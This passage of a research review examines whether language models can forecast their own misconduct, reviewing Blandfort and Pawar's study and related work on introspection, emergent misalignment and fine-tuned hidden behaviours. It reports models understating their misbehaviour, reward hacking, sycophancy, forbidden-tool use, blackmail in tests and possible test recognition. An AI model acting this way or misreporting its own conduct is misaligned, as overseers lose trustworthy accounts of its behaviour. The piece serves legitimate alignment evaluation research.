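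To get a forecast, the researchers described the situation, asked "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action, and required a whole-number percentage. For the generic-agent question, they asked the same about capable AI agents. In another version, they showed the model the exact test items one at a time, asked for a forecast on each, and averaged up to 20 forecasts per condition. Because the forecasts are percentages, a rounded yes can't exaggerate the gap, as it could for whistle-blowing. The forecast and the measurement also concern the same act, which wasn't true of Andric's altruism test.

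With so many possible wordings, some would look good by luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore set aside all of the agentic misalignment evaluation and some conditions from each of the other evaluations for a final test. They chose the wordings using the remaining conditions, wrote down 13 predictions, and then ran the final test once. Nine predictions held fully, one held in part and three failed.

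When asked about sycophancy, Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its answers couldn't show where it was most likely to give way. In the case that the paper illustrates, it also answered 0% about a capable AI assistant. When it saw the exact questions, its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at r = .20. The researchers got a better forecast without asking Llama, by averaging how often the other models gave way in each subject (r = .37).

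### Forecasts of misconduct are lower for "you"

The table gives average errors in percentage points, with B always the forecasting model's own rate. Because of rounding, some gaps are a point off the difference between the other two columns.

| Evaluation | S − B, description | O − B, description | S − O, description | S − B, exact items | O − B, exact items | S − O, exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
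| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −13 | −9 | −1 | −8 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 | −21 | −16 | −5 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 | +15 | +28 | −13 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 | −29 | −19 | −11 |
| τ² policy | −12 | −5 | −6 | −1 | +6 | −8 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 | −33 | −18 | −15 |
| τ² transfer | −38 | −11 | −27 | −17 | −12 | −5 |
| DiscrimEval | −2 | −5 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
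| Capability | −8 | −15 | +7 | +7 | +5 | +2 |

On the six kinds of misconduct, models given only a description forecast rates 15 points lower for "you" than for agents in general (95% confidence interval 11 to 19). When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points (7 to 12). On capability, where a high rate is flattering, naming the model raised the forecast by 7 points, so models weren't simply giving lower numbers for themselves. On DiscrimEval, where neither direction is flattering, naming the model made little difference.

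Blandfort and Pawar committed in advance to testing whether self-forecasts would be too low, and found that they were. They added the comparison with the generic question after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory. All 12 misconduct gaps point the same way, which makes a fluke unlikely, but the 15- and 9-point figures are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest.

The gap between self-forecasts and generic forecasts also doesn't show how accurate either one is. Across all nine evaluations, self-forecasts from a description were 19 points too low on average, and generic forecasts were 7 points too low. The largest gap, 32 points, was on reward hacking, where the generic forecast was 31 points too high and the self-forecast was only 2 points too low. That gap is therefore a poor measure of self-flattery, because nearly all of it came from the error in the generic forecast.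 Without reward hacking, the average gap over the other five kinds of misconduct is about 11 points.

The largest self-error was 42 points, on PropensityBench. The models predicted a rate of 0% for themselves in every condition, so the error equals the average rate at which they used the forbidden tool. That average leaves out three entries that never used it in the final test: GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning. The researchers excluded them because a rate that is the same in every condition leaves no order to predict, but the size of the error can still be measured, and it was zero for all three. Including them would reduce the average error from 42 points to about 32.

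For the same reason, the generic question isn't as clear an improvement as it looks. Its average error is closer to zero because its answers are too high in some evaluations and too low in others. Ignoring direction, the typical error was 27 points for the generic question and 25 for the self-forecast when models had a description, and 24 and 23 points when they had the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar call the generic question with exact items the best-calibrated form of asking they found. That is true on average, since its answers were only 2 points too low, but they were typically no closer to the truth than the self-forecasts. The generic question is the better choice for someone who wants an average over many settings, or who mainly fears underestimating misconduct, but it has no clear advantage for estimating the rate in one particular setting.

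The answers partly show how the models arrived at low figures. In a test of different wordings on the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly 0 when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when the same question was about agents in general. The researchers found that the models tended to answer questions about "you" with a statement of policy ("I would not do that") and questions about agents in general with an estimate of how often the behavior happens. Self-forecasts that stay at 0% in every condition resemble those of the jigsaw students, who expected to help as often in a group as alone.

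Describing the misconduct more explicitly can lower the forecasts further. In preliminary tests on reward hacking, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast an average rate of 75% for itself, and DeepSeek V4 Flash forecast 44%. When the researchers explained that the test counted how often a model picks a wrong answer for points, the forecasts fell to 0% and 8%. Telling the models more about what the test measured therefore made their answers less useful. On PropensityBench, five of the six smaller models forecast exactly 0% when given a full description of how the pressure would mount.

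It is also unclear how much of the 15-point gap would remain if the "other" were always a single named model. The researchers had the six smaller models forecast one another's behaviour by name, and on PropensityBench every model gave the same flat denial about every named model that it gave about itself. Only the question about agents in general produced varied answers. So on that evaluation, the difference was between answers about any particular model and answers about AI agents in general. Critcher and Dunning's students were similarly 14 points more charitable to one random student than to students in general. The researchers ran the named-model comparison on only a few evaluations.

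### Which question identifies the risky situations

The next table gives ordering accuracy, averaged over all 93 combinations, with a flat forecast counted as zero.

| Answers used as the forecast | From a description (r) | With the exact items (r) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | .04 | .24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general | .16 | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | .10 | .35 |

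The self-forecast was nearly useless when the model saw only a description. Seeing the exact items helped a good deal, but the answers still captured less than a third of what measurement noise allowed. The difference between .24 and .28 is not significant, and its confidence interval runs from a .10 advantage for the generic question to a .03 advantage for the self-forecast.

That interval is probably too narrow because it assumes the 93 combinations are independent. Six of the twelve entries come from three models that the researchers ran twice. Sycophancy, reward hacking and capability all use the same exam questions, and the two τ² evaluations score the same recorded conversations. The data therefore show that the self-forecast has no large advantage, but it could still have a small one.

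With only a description, the generic question scored .16 against .04 for the self-forecast, partly because the self-forecast was often 0% throughout. The generic question's lead also depends on the wording. In the main study, the situation addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about agents in general, so a model might have imagined itself in the situation and given its self-forecast as the generic answer. To check, the researchers rewrote everything before the question in the third person and changed only the question's subject. With the exact items, the two versions scored .37 and .38, so the generic answers don't seem to be relabeled self-forecasts. With only a description, the two versions scored .07 and .06. The lead disappeared because the rewriting lowered the generic question's score from .19 to .06 on the same conditions.

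The average of several other models' answers about themselves did better than either question, at .35, but averaging cancels out the odd errors that any one model makes. Comparing single models is a fairer test. With the exact items, a model's answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at .27 on average, and with another model's behaviour at .25. (The .27 differs from the .24 above because this comparison skips models that gave the same answer throughout.) If the answers had described the model giving them, they should have fitted that model much better than the others, but the advantage was only .02.

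The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured rate of the other models, which correlated with it at .53 and didn't involve asking any questions. Comparing this average with asking is unfair, because it requires measurements of other models under the same conditions, which people don't have when they resort to asking. The average is mainly useful for showing how much of a model's behaviour is common to all the models.

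### Was there anything specific to know?

A self-forecast can beat a generic one only where the model differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour is its own with a formula:

self-specific share = 1 − (r-pool / c)²

Here r-pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation the noise allows. If c is .9 and r-pool is .6, the share is 1 − (.6/.9)², or 56%. The share was about 4% for capability, since the same exam subjects are hard for different models, and about 10% for reward hacking. It was 62% for PropensityBench, 69% for τ² transfer, 76% for DiscrimEval and around 97% for τ² policy. The researchers use these figures only to rank the evaluations, because the values depend on which models are in the pool.

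The lack of an advantage for the self-forecast on capability therefore means very little. On the four evaluations with the largest shares, the exact-item self-forecast and the generic forecast both averaged about .16, but the self-forecast led by about .20 on each of the τ² evaluations and the generic forecast led by .37 on PropensityBench. The τ² evaluations have only seven conditions each, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers will correlate beyond ±.75 about one time in twenty. Models also saw only the opening of these long interactions, so a poor forecast may show only that it is hard to predict how a conversation will go. The evidence is weakest for agents working over many steps, where a model's own account of its behaviour would be most useful.

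When the researchers held the other models' average behaviour constant, self-forecasts from a description had no reliable remaining correlation with the model's own behaviour (.04, with an interval that includes zero). Forecasts with the exact items kept a correlation of .12 (interval .05 to .20), mostly from DiscrimEval and sycophancy. This doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model could get the same result by noticing something in a question that affects any assistant but happens to be missing from this pool's average.

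If a model draws on self-knowledge when asked about "you", then in conditions where it rates itself worse relative to agents in general, it should also behave worse relative to other models. The researchers tested this with and without the exact items, and with both ways of describing the situation. The four correlations were −.02, .02, −.03 and .05, and every interval included zero. Asking about "you" rather than agents in general changed the order of a model's forecasts as well as their level, but didn't bring them closer to what was distinctive about that model's behavior. Averaging the two answers didn't help either.

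Giving a model its own record made little difference. When models were given their own measured rates in other conditions, their forecasts correlated with their behaviour at .19. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, made as an outside analyst with the same record, correlated at .28. In a separate test, the same smaller models were given both kinds of record, and they did no better with their own (.24) than with another model's (.25).

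### Larger models

This study found no sign that larger models know themselves better than smaller ones. Only four evaluations allowed a fair comparison, all of them single questions or short exchanges. On these, the larger models' self-forecasts from a description scored .02 higher than the smaller models' (interval −.12 to .17). With the exact items, the larger models scored .36 and the smaller models .32.

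Blandfort and Pawar planned to claim that size gives no advantage if they could rule out an advantage of .05 or more. They couldn't, so they report only that they didn't detect one. Across the twelve entries, models with better exam scores tended to have better self-forecasts (r = .48, p ≈ .12). That could be chance, but a larger set of models might show a real trend.

With the exact items, turning on reasoning improved the self-forecast by .06 for GPT-5.5 and .19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but improved the generic forecast by .26 and .28. For Claude Sonnet 5, both fell slightly. The larger models' answers also fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Where the models improved, they seem to have become better at predicting what an AI assistant does with a given question, more than gaining self-knowledge.

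The safest of the larger models never blackmailed anyone, so they had no pattern of blackmail to predict. They may have behaved well because they recognised the test, since a forbidden tool placed conspicuously in front of an agent is a strong clue. If so, the 0% forecasts that were exactly right in the laboratory could be wrong once the models are deployed. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't detect whether the models recognised the test.

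### Other studies of what models report about themselves

The study seems to have no published replication or critique as of October 2026. Several other 2026 papers compare self-reports with behaviour, but none pairs a question about "you" with one about agents in general.

The closest study is *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examined everyday working habits, such as whether an assistant asks the user questions or states its assumptions. Song and colleagues ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and classified each model's behaviour on 23 habits. They then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, against 33.3% for random guessing. The models did have distinct habits to report, because when Song and colleagues built a profile of each model from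 half the tasks, they could pick out the same model from profiles built on the other half about 90% of the time.

These results also leave open whether newer models do better. GPT-5.6 Terra matched on 16 of the 23 habits and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8, but a model can score well because its habits are typical. Asking about a generic agent would be the obvious way to check for this.

Models' self-reports match their behavior even less well when models are ranked against one another, as human studies rank people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and a judging model agreed moderately well about how the models behaved (average r = .51), and best about how guarded, or cautious, each model was. But the models' own ratings of their guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −.14. Self-rated wordiness also did not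 reliably predict how many words a model produced (r = .12).

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models' self-reports can match their behaviour within one conversation, but that much of this match disappears when the two come from separate conversations. The match persisted best for implicit bias and, in part, for honesty. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions more stable across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match. A model that has just described itself as careful has that description in its context, so acting carefully is consistent with the conversation so far. This is a little like Sherman's experiments, in which people tended to do what they had forecast. A test that asks for a self-report and measures behaviour in the same conversation can therefore make self-reports look more trustworthy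 than they are.

### What an answer to "would you?" is worth

If a company wants an AI agent to handle refunds and asks the model whether it would break the refund rules for a customer who kept insisting, the model will probably say no. On PropensityBench, three entries that never used the forbidden tool gave this answer, but so did nine entries that used it about 42% of the time on average. The company therefore can't tell from the answer whether its model is safe.

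The company could instead ask the model what capable AI agents in general would do, which applies Dunning's advice for people to a model. The evidence here suggests that the answer would probably be a higher figure than the model would give for itself, and no less accurate. But it would describe AI agents in general, so it couldn't help the company choose between two models. It might also be wrong by 20 or 30 points in either direction, as it was on reward hacking and PropensityBench. The wording also matters, because a third-person description removed most of the generic question's ability to rank situations when the models had no other information.

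Showing a model the actual cases improved the self-forecast's correlation from .04 to .24, a bigger gain than any change of subject. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding in humans: people's answers to hypothetical moral problems diverge more from their behaviour when the problem comes with less context. The company should therefore paste in real refund requests instead of describing them.

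Asking for a comparison also works better than asking for a rate. When the model was asked in which of two situations it was more likely to take the action, its answers correlated with its behaviour at .22, against .04 for the direct question. On PropensityBench, where direct answers were all zero, the correlation for comparisons was .21. A model can choose between two situations without stating that it would misbehave in either. The company would learn which requests most need testing, but not how often the agent would break the rules.

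Other methods of overcoming the denial worked less well. One method, borrowed from survey research, asks people how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, so that nobody has to admit to a particular item. With the six smaller models, this produced forecasts that had no correlation with behaviour (r = .00). Rephrasing the question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced useful answers about PropensityBench from Llama 4 Maverick (r = .47) but not from the other models tested.

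If the company can run the agent, a trial is better than asking it questions, but a trial that imitates the real task can also mislead. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write scenarios similar to the real tests, ran the tested models through them, and used the results as forecasts. This was the best method they tried on agentic misalignment, with a correlation of .56, but its average across all nine evaluations was only .14. Giving the scenario writer the real test items lowered the correlation on agentic misalignment to .27. The new scenarios copied the email inbox format of the originals but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. A trial using simple refund requests from cooperative customers would have the same weakness.

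## Evidence that models know something specific about themselves

In Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, a model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour barely better than they matched other models' behaviour. Other researchers have reported a much larger gap, mostly using different tests. They are looking for privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same information would lack.

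The design of such a study determines how much it can show about moral self-forecasts. If no outside forecaster had the same information, an accurate self-forecast may reflect only general knowledge of AI assistants. If the model predicted a single answer, the result may not extend to predicting how often it does something across many situations, which a company needs to know before it deploys an agent. If the behaviour had no moral side, the study can't test whether the model's self-forecasts are biased towards flattering answers.

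### Predicting one's own next answer

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. They then gave the model the prompt by itself in a separate conversation and checked the prediction against its answer. The model had to predict without any written reasoning, so it couldn't write out its answer and inspect it.

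Before extra training, the models were bad at this. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further, on 30,000 examples of its own answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4% on kinds of task that the training had not included.

To see whether this was privileged access, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's answers.

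| Model whose answers are being predicted | Accuracy of the model itself (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |

Neither a lack of ability nor a lack of examples explains why GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o is the more capable model, and its accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

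The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If it had only memorised its past answers, its predictions should have matched the old ones better.

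Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. When a model is asked for the second character of its reply, it may work out internally what it would say and then report that character. This would explain why the models' forecasts changed when their behaviour did. It would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character, since a model can't work out a whole story before producing its first word.

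The outside forecaster in this study had the same information, but each prediction was about one short answer, and few of the questions had any moral content. The behaviour closest to misconduct was sycophancy, changing an answer in response to a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this behaviour in Llama with 76.5% accuracy, just as well as Llama predicted its own (74.5%).

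### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model may predict itself best because no other model is as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the many differences between two models trained on different data could give one of them an advantage at predicting itself without any introspection. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a closely similar model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes evidence that models are better at predicting models similar to them, with no extra advantage at predicting themselves.

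This objection is compatible with self-simulation. A near-copy of Llama that works out its own answer to a prompt will usually get Llama's answer too. Llama's self-forecast would still contain information that GPT-4o lacks, but Llama would have it because it computes the forecast in the same way as the answer, and a near-copy would have it too. People could then learn about as much about a new model's behavior by asking its previous version as by asking the new model.

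Later tests of privileged access have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about how their own and each other's answers would change if someone altered the prompt. Training helped a good deal, but each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This counts against privileged access, although perhaps not by much for larger models. Binder and colleagues had found an advantage of only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, which they attributed to its weaker general abilities, so they might have expected little advantage in models this small.

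*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite when it tested explanations instead of forecasts. It measured how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour. These explanations helped more than ones written by outside models that could see only the inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from a model having seen its own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had the advantage too. This is good evidence that a model's explanations can contain information specific to that model. But explaining one's behaviour is easier than forecasting what one would do in a new situation.

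Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without special training, and one of their four tasks was moral. They gave a model an ethical dilemma with two options and had it reason in writing ten times to measure how often it chose each. Then, without letting it reason, they asked it to predict its choice and, separately, to choose. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its snap choices were. So the model could predict, at least to some extent, that it would change its mind after thinking.

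That comparison didn't include predictions by other models, which might also know which option an AI assistant tends to settle on after some thought. Naphade and colleagues did include them elsewhere, and found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). But this result pools the dilemmas with three tasks unrelated to morality, such as predicting the seventh word of one's own reply, so it doesn't show that a model has an advantage in predicting its own moral choices. The dilemma task also measured how often a model would pick an option in one dilemma, not in which dilemmas it would behave badly.

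Lindsey's own experiments tested whether a Claude model can detect changes to its internal states. He added a concept such as "all caps" to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Nobody who saw only the text could have done this, because the injection didn't change the text. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

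Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that steered the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four freely downloadable models often reported injections in these trials too, so the models may only have noticed that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They accept that Binder's result shows privileged access, but say that a model could produce it by simulating its own answer, without representing anything about its own states. This hardly matters for forecasting behaviour, since a correct simulated answer is as useful as a correct introspected one.

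### Models trained to misbehave

Models usually understate their own misconduct, so it would be informative if a model that had learned to misbehave admitted it. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code or making high-risk decisions, without ever describing the habit in words. The models could later describe it themselves, in statements such as "The code I write is insecure."

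A forecaster who knew only about AI assistants in general would have got this wrong, so the models' answers did contain information specific to themselves. But someone who had read the training examples could have given the same answers. Binder and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of introspection, because the fact follows from the training data. The models' answers would still be useful to someone who can't see that data.

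Vaugrante and colleagues induced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code, then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

At each stage, they gave the model 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and another model scored how harmful the worst of the ten replies was. They also had the model rate itself on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

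| Stage | Harmfulness, trivia | Self-rating, trivia | Harmfulness, code | Self-rating, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | .07 | .04 | .07 | .04 |
| After bad examples | .71 | .62 | .39 | .36 |
| After good examples | .43 | .14 | .24 | .23 |

Models trained to misbehave rate themselves worse. Across 15 models (three originals, six misaligned and six retrained), self-ratings and harmfulness had a rank correlation of .79. A fairly small amount of training can reverse a model's favourable self-description.

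The trivia models are the weaker evidence, although their self-ratings changed most. They were trained to answer questions incorrectly, so they might call themselves evil as one more wrong answer. The code models were not trained to do this, and their self-ratings still rose from .04 to .36.

After retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings fell most of the way back to the original level, but their harmfulness fell by less than half. The gap was largest in the two smaller versions. The two scores measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a level error. Still, anyone relying on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

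The study had no outside forecaster. It also didn't ask the models to rate AI assistants in general, so it can't show what happened to the self-other gap. A misaligned model might rate every other assistant just as badly as itself. A rating of a model's character is even less specific than a rate of behavior, since it doesn't predict what the model would do in any particular situation.

Models are worse at describing habits that appear only under narrow conditions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) cite earlier work that found this ability severely limited in such cases, and they try to restore it. They fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen3-14B to have seven hidden behaviours, such as replying in French after a rare trigger or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. When asked about themselves, such models tend to give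 generic statements about being helpful and harmless.

The method compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning examples with its activations on ordinary prompts to find a pattern associated with the new behaviour. It then trains a small add-on that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" With the add-on, the model reported all seven behaviours. An earlier method, which trains one add-on for use with any model, had success rates ranging from 100% to zero. Where it failed completely, it named a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

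This suggests that a model can contain usable information about its own habits that it doesn't report when simply asked. It is less clear how much of this information an outsider would lack, because the method needs the model's fine-tuning data, and another model could read the same data and describe what it teaches. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports went beyond the data, because they predicted broad misalignment that wasn't obvious from the examples. An outsider who knew about emergent misalignment might have predicted that too. The reports also describe a habit, not how often the model acts on it.

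### Self-modelling and stated preferences

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked the most varied set of questions, in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They gave 18 models nine types of question about their own behaviour, including whether a change to the prompt would change their answer and how likely their reply was to contain a given feature. A quarter of the prompts came from each of four collections, on maths, coding, safety and fairness, so about half concerned moral matters.

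Raw accuracy can mislead in such a test. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting that its answer won't change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor based only on the model's overall tendencies, not on the particular question. By this measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect, and on some tasks smaller models did better than several leading ones.

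Some of the mistakes resemble those of the jigsaw students, who expected that the presence of others wouldn't affect them. Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement into a maths problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that it would make no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that a request to introduce three variables with odd names wouldn't change how it wrote a short program, but the request changed the program in three of five samples. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show that models generally underestimate how much circumstances affect them. People do underestimate this, so it would be worth checking whether models do too.

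Training improved the skill of models in three open families, and some of the improvement carried over to types of question left out of training. But in comparisons across models, the gains did not consistently look like privileged access. A model can get better at these questions by learning how language models in general react to a changed prompt.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured which organisations and other entities five leading models preferred. They then tested whether these preferences predicted what the models did when nobody had told them to act on their preferences. All five gave donation advice in line with their stated preferences, and refused more often when a user asked them to recommend donating to an entity they liked less.

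The link was weaker when the models performed tasks. On a reading quiz, two models were slightly more accurate when the task involved an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. On complex tasks in which the model acted as an agent, the researchers found no effect. Stated preferences therefore predicted the models' recommendations much better than their performance. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that a model might secretly do poor work for people it dislikes.

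However, a model's preferences are not forecasts of its advice, and Blandfort and Pawar object that studies of this kind lack a comparison prediction made without consulting the model. If all five models prefer much the same charities, one model's preferences might predict another's advice as well as that model's own preferences do.

The table compares the main studies on the features that matter for moral self-forecasts.

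| Study | Outsider with the same information? | What the model predicted or described | Moral behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes | One answer | A little |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Yes | One answer | Not the focus |
| Naphade and colleagues | Yes | One reply, or its choices in one dilemma | One task in four |
| Betley and colleagues | No | A habit, in words | Partly |
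| Vaugrante and colleagues | No | Its general character | Yes |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | No | A habit, in words | Partly |
| Zeng and colleagues | In the training experiments | One answer, or a rate for one prompt | About half the prompts |
| Slama and colleagues | No | Which entities it preferred | Partly |

None of these studies tested whether a model is better than an outsider at predicting the situations in which it will misbehave. The studies that compared a model with a fair outsider were mostly about single answers, and the one most clearly about misconduct made no such comparison.

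### Training a model on its own record

A model that can learn to predict its next answer might also learn to predict how often it answers a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using each model's tendency to agree. They measured this tendency on a published set of yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behaviour. Answering yes claims the behaviour in some questions, and answering no claims it in others. A model that tends to say yes will claim the behaviour more often on the first kind, and the difference measures that tendency. Blandfort and Pawar chose it because it varies a good deal between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants shouldn't help much in predicting it.

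The researchers showed the model several example questions, asked how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to, and trained it to give the number they had measured for it. They then measured its behaviour again, because the training might have changed it. The table shows how well the forecasts correlated with behaviour on 40 categories left out of training.

| Model | Before training (r) | After training, with its new behaviour (r) | After training, with its old behaviour (r) | Average change in the habit (points) |
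|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 |

All four models got better at predicting themselves. But the same weights produce a model's forecasts and its behaviour, so training it to forecast can change how it behaves. The training data describe its behaviour before training, so a researcher who checks the forecasts against them may credit the model with self-knowledge when it is describing how it used to behave. Fixing this would require measuring the behaviour again, retraining, and repeating until the behaviour stopped changing.

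Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes its old behaviour. Their figures support that description better for Qwen. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour (.95 against .85), while Llama's matched its new behaviour more closely (.93 against .74). Unless two columns of the results are swapped, Qwen is the only one of the four models whose forecasts clearly fit its old behaviour better.

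Two of the models also predicted this habit well, at .76, before any training. That is much better than the self-forecasts in the nine evaluations and is the best sign of self-knowledge in the paper. But the published results include no outside forecaster for this habit, so we can't tell how much of the .76 depended on the models predicting themselves.

The benefits of the training were narrow. On DiscrimEval, which tests for discrimination in decisions such as loans, Llama's self-forecasts improved by .22. But its behaviour had also become more like that of other models, so their average behaviour predicted it better by .13, leaving a gain of .09 specific to Llama. The equivalent gain was .29 for Gemma, .07 for Qwen and .14 for DeepSeek. There was no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam performance. On PropensityBench, where models can use a forbidden tool, Gemma's forecasts with the exact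 items rose from .12 to .72, but Llama's fell from .51 to −.13.

The researchers also repeated Binder's kind of training, with 30,000 examples of single answers. Accuracy in predicting their own next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama and from 34.2% to 70.2% for a smaller Qwen model. Their self-forecasts of rates barely moved when they were given only a description of the situation, from .18 to .19 for Llama and from .13 to .20 for Qwen. Predicting one's answer to a prompt and knowing how often one does something across many prompts seem to be separate abilities, which may explain why Binder's models appeared to know themselves and the models in the nine evaluations did not.

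Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason, which they label as interpretation. A model computes its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training only has to teach it to report something it already computes. It doesn't compute its rate across a thousand prompts while processing any one of them.

In principle, a model could get around this by predicting its answer to each question and averaging the results. The forecasts with exact items work much like this. But after the training on single answers, these forecasts improved only from .45 to .50 for Llama and from .23 to .24 for Qwen, and they got worse for Gemma and DeepSeek. On PropensityBench, self-forecasts made from a description were uninformative both before and after this training.

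## Where a model's asymmetry could come from

Models predict that they will behave better than people and commit less misconduct than AI agents in general. One explanation is that they imitate the human text they are trained on. If people write more kindly about "I" than about "they", models will learn to do the same. The gap should then already exist in the base model, before post-training, and persist when a post-trained model speaks as an ordinary person.

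Another explanation is post-training, which teaches a model to speak as a well-behaved assistant. If so, the gap should be small in the base model and grow during post-training. It should be widest for conduct that developers forbid, where the model may flatly deny that it would act that way.

The remaining explanation is that the model's predictions are accurate because assistants really do behave better than people. In that case, the measured difference in behaviour should account for the whole gap between its predictions for itself and for people, and both predictions should be correct. More than one explanation could be true, since post-training could make a model behave better and also lead it to overstate how much better.

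### Do models simply behave better?

Accuracy does not explain why models rate themselves above AI agents in general. Averaged over Blandfort and Pawar's six kinds of misconduct, models' forecasts of their own misconduct from a description were about 22 points below their measured rates, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were about 7 points below. If the models had rated themselves more favourably because they behaved better, their self-forecasts should have been at least as close to the measured rates as their general forecasts. These averages leave out models that never misbehaved, but on PropensityBench those models gave the same 0% forecast as models that often misbehaved.

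The gap between a model's forecasts for itself and for people is harder to judge, because no known study has scored both forecasts against behaviour for the same act. In an obedience experiment, for example, a model might forecast a 0% chance that it would go to the last switch and a 65% chance that a person would, which is the rate Milgram found. The 11 models that Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested pressed the last button in 20% of runs. At that rate, 45 points of the 65-point gap would be a real difference and 20 would be the model's error about itself. In Ben-Zion's version, agents reached the end in 79% of runs. At that rate, the model would be more obedient than people, and its error about itself would be 79 points, more than the whole gap. Accuracy could therefore explain more than two-thirds of such a gap or none of it.

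### What post-training changes

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the whistle-blowing study, also compared models with different post-training. It tested OLMo models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in a version tuned to follow instructions and a version tuned to reason before answering.

Three of the four variants answered yes more often about themselves than about people (99% against 78%, 61% against 13%, and 53% against 11%). The fourth reversed the usual gap, answering yes 60% of the time about itself and 75% of the time about people. The gap varied so much that size, type of tuning or both must matter a good deal.

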